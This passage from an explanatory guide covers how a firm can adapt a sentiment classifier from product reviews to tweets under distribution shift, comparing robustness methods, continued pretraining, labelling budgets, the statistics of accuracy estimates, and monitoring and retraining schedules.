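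The firm should also read the tweets that its model gets wrong, because an error can have several possible causes, each with different signs.

| Cause | Sign | Response to try |
|---|---|---|
| New vocabulary or topics | Errors cluster on tweets whose words or subjects are rare in reviews | Pretrain on tweets or label more of them |
| Changed label rates | Label shares differ, but accuracy within each label has barely changed | Rescale the predicted probabilities |
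| Changed label meaning | Staff who apply the definitions used for reviews agree with the model | Settle on one definition and relabel |
| Failed shortcut | Deleting "refund" changes the prediction | Balance the groups or use GroupDRO |

Correcting for label rates needs no retraining. The firm multiplies each label's predicted probability by the ratio of that label's share among tweets to its share among reviews, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the lukewarm text in the opening section, this changes the prediction from positive to negative.

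Changes in label rates may still explain little of a drop in performance. Miller and colleagues predicted scores on their new question-answering sets from the changed mix of answer types, and the predictions were far too high. Calderon and colleagues found that when label rates were allowed to differ between domains, the average drop stayed low but the worst drops became much larger.

Having two people label each tweet helps identify unclear labels. In Miller and colleagues' data, model performance fell proportionally less on questions where the human labellers agreed.

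### Which methods suit which shift

Ye and colleagues distinguish diversity shift, which comes from features that only one source contains, from correlation shift, which comes from shared features whose relation to the label changes. For a feature with discrete values $z$, their measures are

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\sum_{z:\,p(z)q(z)=0}|p(z)-q(z)|,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\sum_{z:\,p(z)q(z)\ne0}\sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|.$$

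If half the tweets and none of the reviews have hashtags, hashtags contribute 0.25 to the diversity shift. Suppose a fifth of the reviews and a fifth of the tweets mention a refund. If 90% of those reviews but 50% of those tweets are negative, these texts contribute 0.08 to the correlation shift.

The experiments, all on images, compared 15 robustness methods with plain training. A method gained a point for each dataset on which it beat plain training by more than the standard error, and lost a point for each on which it trailed by more than the standard error. No method outscored plain training under both kinds of shift. The three that led under diversity shift fell behind plain training under correlation shift, while V-REx and GroupDRO did the reverse.

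This scoring makes the pattern look firmer than it is. The advantage of V-REx and GroupDRO under correlation shift comes entirely from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset. On one dataset of photographs and sketches, the standard error for plain training rounded to zero, so one method gained a point for a lead of 0.1 percentage points.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, including text, trying 16 combinations of settings for each and repeating the best with three seeds. When group labels were unavailable, the algorithms improved worst-group accuracy if the training data contained shortcuts or rare labels. They helped little when some groups were rare, and not at all when groups were missing from the training data.

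The table gives worst-group accuracy on the three text datasets. The clinical notes come from hospital patients, and the task is to predict death.

| Method, without group labels | MultiNLI (%) | CivilComments (%) | Clinical notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.2 ± 1.2 | 80.4 ± 0.2 |
| GroupDRO, applied to labels | 64.1 ± 0.8 | 61.5 ± 1.8 | 83.7 ± 0.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 65.1 ± 1.6 | 51.0 ± 4.2 | 83.8 ± 0.1 |
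| Last layer retrained, balanced by label | 65.4 ± 0.2 | 67.8 ± 0.3 | 83.4 ± 0.0 |
| Focal loss | 62.4 ± 2.0 | 61.9 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 9.8 |

The study classifies MultiNLI as a case of rare groups, and none of the methods it tested gained more than 0.4 points on that dataset. But GroupDRO gained about 10 points on it when Idrissi and colleagues supplied group labels. The methods may therefore have failed more because they lacked group labels than because of the kind of shift. Balancing labels gave the clearest gains on clinical notes, where one label is rare.

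A firm that has no group labels can stop training when accuracy on the worst label peaks. On six of the datasets, this lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points compared with stopping at the best worst-group score. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points. However, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst label, so a firm may get more false alarms.

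Moving from reviews to tweets most resembles the case where groups are missing from the training data, and all the datasets for that case contain images.

Real shifts often combine several kinds. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, again using only images. Combined shifts usually lowered accuracy more than single ones, but when a shortcut was already present, adding another shift barely lowered it further.

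In the 2025 study, unlike in Ye and colleagues' work, a method that helped with one shift tended to help with others. The choice of methods may explain part of this disagreement. The best ones were standard image augmentations, which also raised accuracy when there was no shift, so they probably produced better models in general. Pretraining had a larger effect, raising the average accuracy of ResNet-18 on the datasets with controlled shifts from 62.4% to 81.5%. With pretraining, the best augmentation reached 85.9% and GroupDRO 81.2%. Random word edits have a much weaker record on text, so the firm should not expect similar gains from them.

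### Unlabelled target text

Continued pretraining trains a language model further on unlabelled text before fine-tuning. Gururangan and colleagues tested it with RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five seeds.

| Task | No further pretraining | Pretraining on the same field | Pretraining on an unrelated field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of citations, computer science | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
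| Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| News topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Helpfulness of Amazon reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sentiment of IMDb reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

The gains were largest in scientific fields, whose vocabulary differed most from the original pretraining text. The 12-point gain on citations was measured on only 139 test examples, so its size is uncertain. Pretraining on an unrelated field usually lowered performance.

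A small collection of closely matched text can help more than a large, more general one. With 500 labelled examples from medical abstracts, plain fine-tuning scored 79.3. Pretraining on 25 million biomedical documents (47 gigabytes) raised the score to 82.5, while using 180,000 unlabelled examples from the task's own source (27 megabytes) raised it to 83.4. The firm should therefore start with tweets about its own kind of product.

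In these experiments, however, the labelled training examples came from the same source as the test examples, whereas the firm has labels only for reviews. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tested something closer to the firm's situation by adding unlabelled text to two WILDS datasets. This text came from the target reviewers for Amazon and from about 1.5 million additional comments for CivilComments.

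| Method | Amazon, 10th-percentile reviewer (%) | CivilComments, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning (balanced by label for CivilComments) | 54.2 | 66.6 |
| Continued pretraining | 53.9 | 65.7 |
| Training on the model's own predicted labels | 52.3 | 66.9 |
| CORAL | 53.3 | n/a |
| Plain fine-tuning with true labels for the extra text | 56.4 | 69.4 |

No method clearly beat plain fine-tuning. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining text already resembled these reviews and comments. There was also little room for improvement, since even true labels added only 2.2 and 2.8 points. On satellite images, by contrast, true labels raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 58.7%.

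Neither text dataset involves a shift to a new kind of writing, so unlabelled tweets may help the firm more than these results suggest. *Pre-train or Annotate?* (Bai, Ritter and Xu, 2021) cites two earlier studies that found pretraining on target text effective without target labels. Current models were probably trained on far more social media text than BERT was, which would reduce the benefit.

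### Labelled target text

Bai and colleagues compared how much pretraining and labels help when the same amount is spent on each. They trained models to find the names of substances, equipment and similar items in descriptions of laboratory procedures. Students labelled sentences for $13 an hour. Pretraining a specialised model, ProcBERT, cost $620. All models could also use labelled text from another source. In the table, that source is journal articles and the target is chemical patents.

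| Budget | BERT-large, all money spent on labels: F1 (labelled sentences) | ProcBERT, the rest spent on labels: F1 (labelled sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | 93.3 (1,166) | 91.1 (133) |
| $1,500 | 94.1 (2,500) | 94.7 (1,466) |
| $2,300 | 94.8 (3,833) | 95.2 (2,800) |

Spending the whole budget on labels worked best below about $800, at 2021 prices. With larger budgets, spending on both labels and pretraining worked better, though here by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. A firm that can reuse the pretrained model for several tasks can spread the cost of pretraining across them.

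The first few hundred target labels were especially useful. When journal articles were the target, increasing the number of labelled target sentences from 78 to 862 raised ProcBERT's score from 68.3 to 76.8 with one source of additional training data and from 72.9 to 77.6 with another.

Labelling only the texts that seem closest to the target can hurt performance. In *Domain Adaptation from Scratch* (2022), a rule that did this chose most of its examples from the nearest available source, and performance at recognising names fell sharply. With that source removed from the pool, the rule beat the baseline by an average of 4.3%. A random sample of tweets avoids this problem, and the firm needs one anyway to estimate accuracy.

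### One point of robustness or 500 labels

Suppose a team's model is right on about half of all tweets, and the team has time either to tune a robustness method, with an expected gain of one point, or to label 500 random tweets. At one minute per tweet and $13 an hour, the labels would cost about $108.

With $n$ labelled tweets and accuracy $a$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}}\approx0.022.$$

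The 95% interval is therefore about 4.4 points on either side of the measured accuracy. This is narrow enough to distinguish 50% from 60%, but not from 52%.

Testing two models on the same tweets gives a more precise comparison, because tweets that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference in accuracy. If exactly one model is right on a share $D$ of the $n$ tweets, the standard error of a small difference is about $\sqrt{D/n}$. A real difference of 2.8 standard errors has about an 80% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level.

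| Tweets that exactly one model gets right (%) | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference detectable 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

With $D=10\%$, a method that is truly one point better than plain fine-tuning has only about an 11% chance of showing a significant gain on 500 tweets, and about a one in four chance of scoring worse. Detecting that gain 80% of the time would take about 7,800 labelled tweets. Variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

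The team should label the tweets first. At 50% accuracy, the sample would contain about 250 errors to sort, enough to reveal a common problem such as a different meaning of "neutral", which a robustness method cannot fix. The tweets can also improve the model. The team could train on the reviews plus 400 tweets, test on the other 100, and do this five times so that each tweet is in the test set once. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred target labels can add several points, though their task was different. If the team already had 10,000 labelled tweets, another 500 would add little, and tuning the method might be a better use of its time.

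### Monitoring and retraining

Tweets will keep changing after the firm has adapted its model, so each month it can compare a sample of new tweets with its training data. It also needs a baseline from random splits of the same data. When Seegmiller and Preum compared prompts from different user groups, MAUVE was far below its random baseline. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, was 0.49 against a baseline of 0.57, and perplexity stayed close to its baseline. MAUVE was thus the most sensitive of the three measures. If MAUVE falls well below its baseline, the firm should label new tweets and check the model's accuracy before paying for retraining, since a change in the inputs need not reduce accuracy.

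Routine labelling can catch changes that input measures miss. At 80% accuracy, labelling 100 random tweets a month gives a standard error of 4 points, and pooling three months reduces it to 2.3. This is precise enough to detect a serious failure but not a decline of half a point a month.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats retraining as a trade-off between the cost of errors and the cost of a new model. Let $c$ be the cost of retraining, $e$ the cost of one error, $N$ the number of predictions per month and $L_t$ the error rate in month $t$. Set $\theta_t=1$ in months when the firm retrains and 0 otherwise. Dividing the total cost by $eN$ gives

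$$\sum_t(L_t+\alpha\theta_t),\qquad \alpha=\frac{c}{eN}.$$

Suppose retraining costs $400, an error costs $0.20 and the model labels 20,000 tweets a month, so $\alpha=0.1$. Retraining then pays for itself if the monthly reductions in error rate add up to 10 percentage points, such as 2 points a month for five months.

If the error rate rises by $d$ each month and retraining resets it, retraining every $k$ months adds an average monthly cost of $d(k-1)/2+\alpha/k$, which is lowest near $k=\sqrt{2\alpha/d}$. The firm should retrain every four or five months if the error rate rises by 1 point a month, and about every ten months if it rises by 0.2 points. Koh and colleagues measured small losses over time on Amazon reviews, so some review classifiers may need retraining even less often.

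*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that retraining only when it seems worthwhile cuts retraining-related costs by about 73% compared with continuous retraining, with a modest loss in the model's ability to separate the classes. Before the firm replaces its model, it should test the old and new versions on the same recent tweets, excluding any that either version was trained on.
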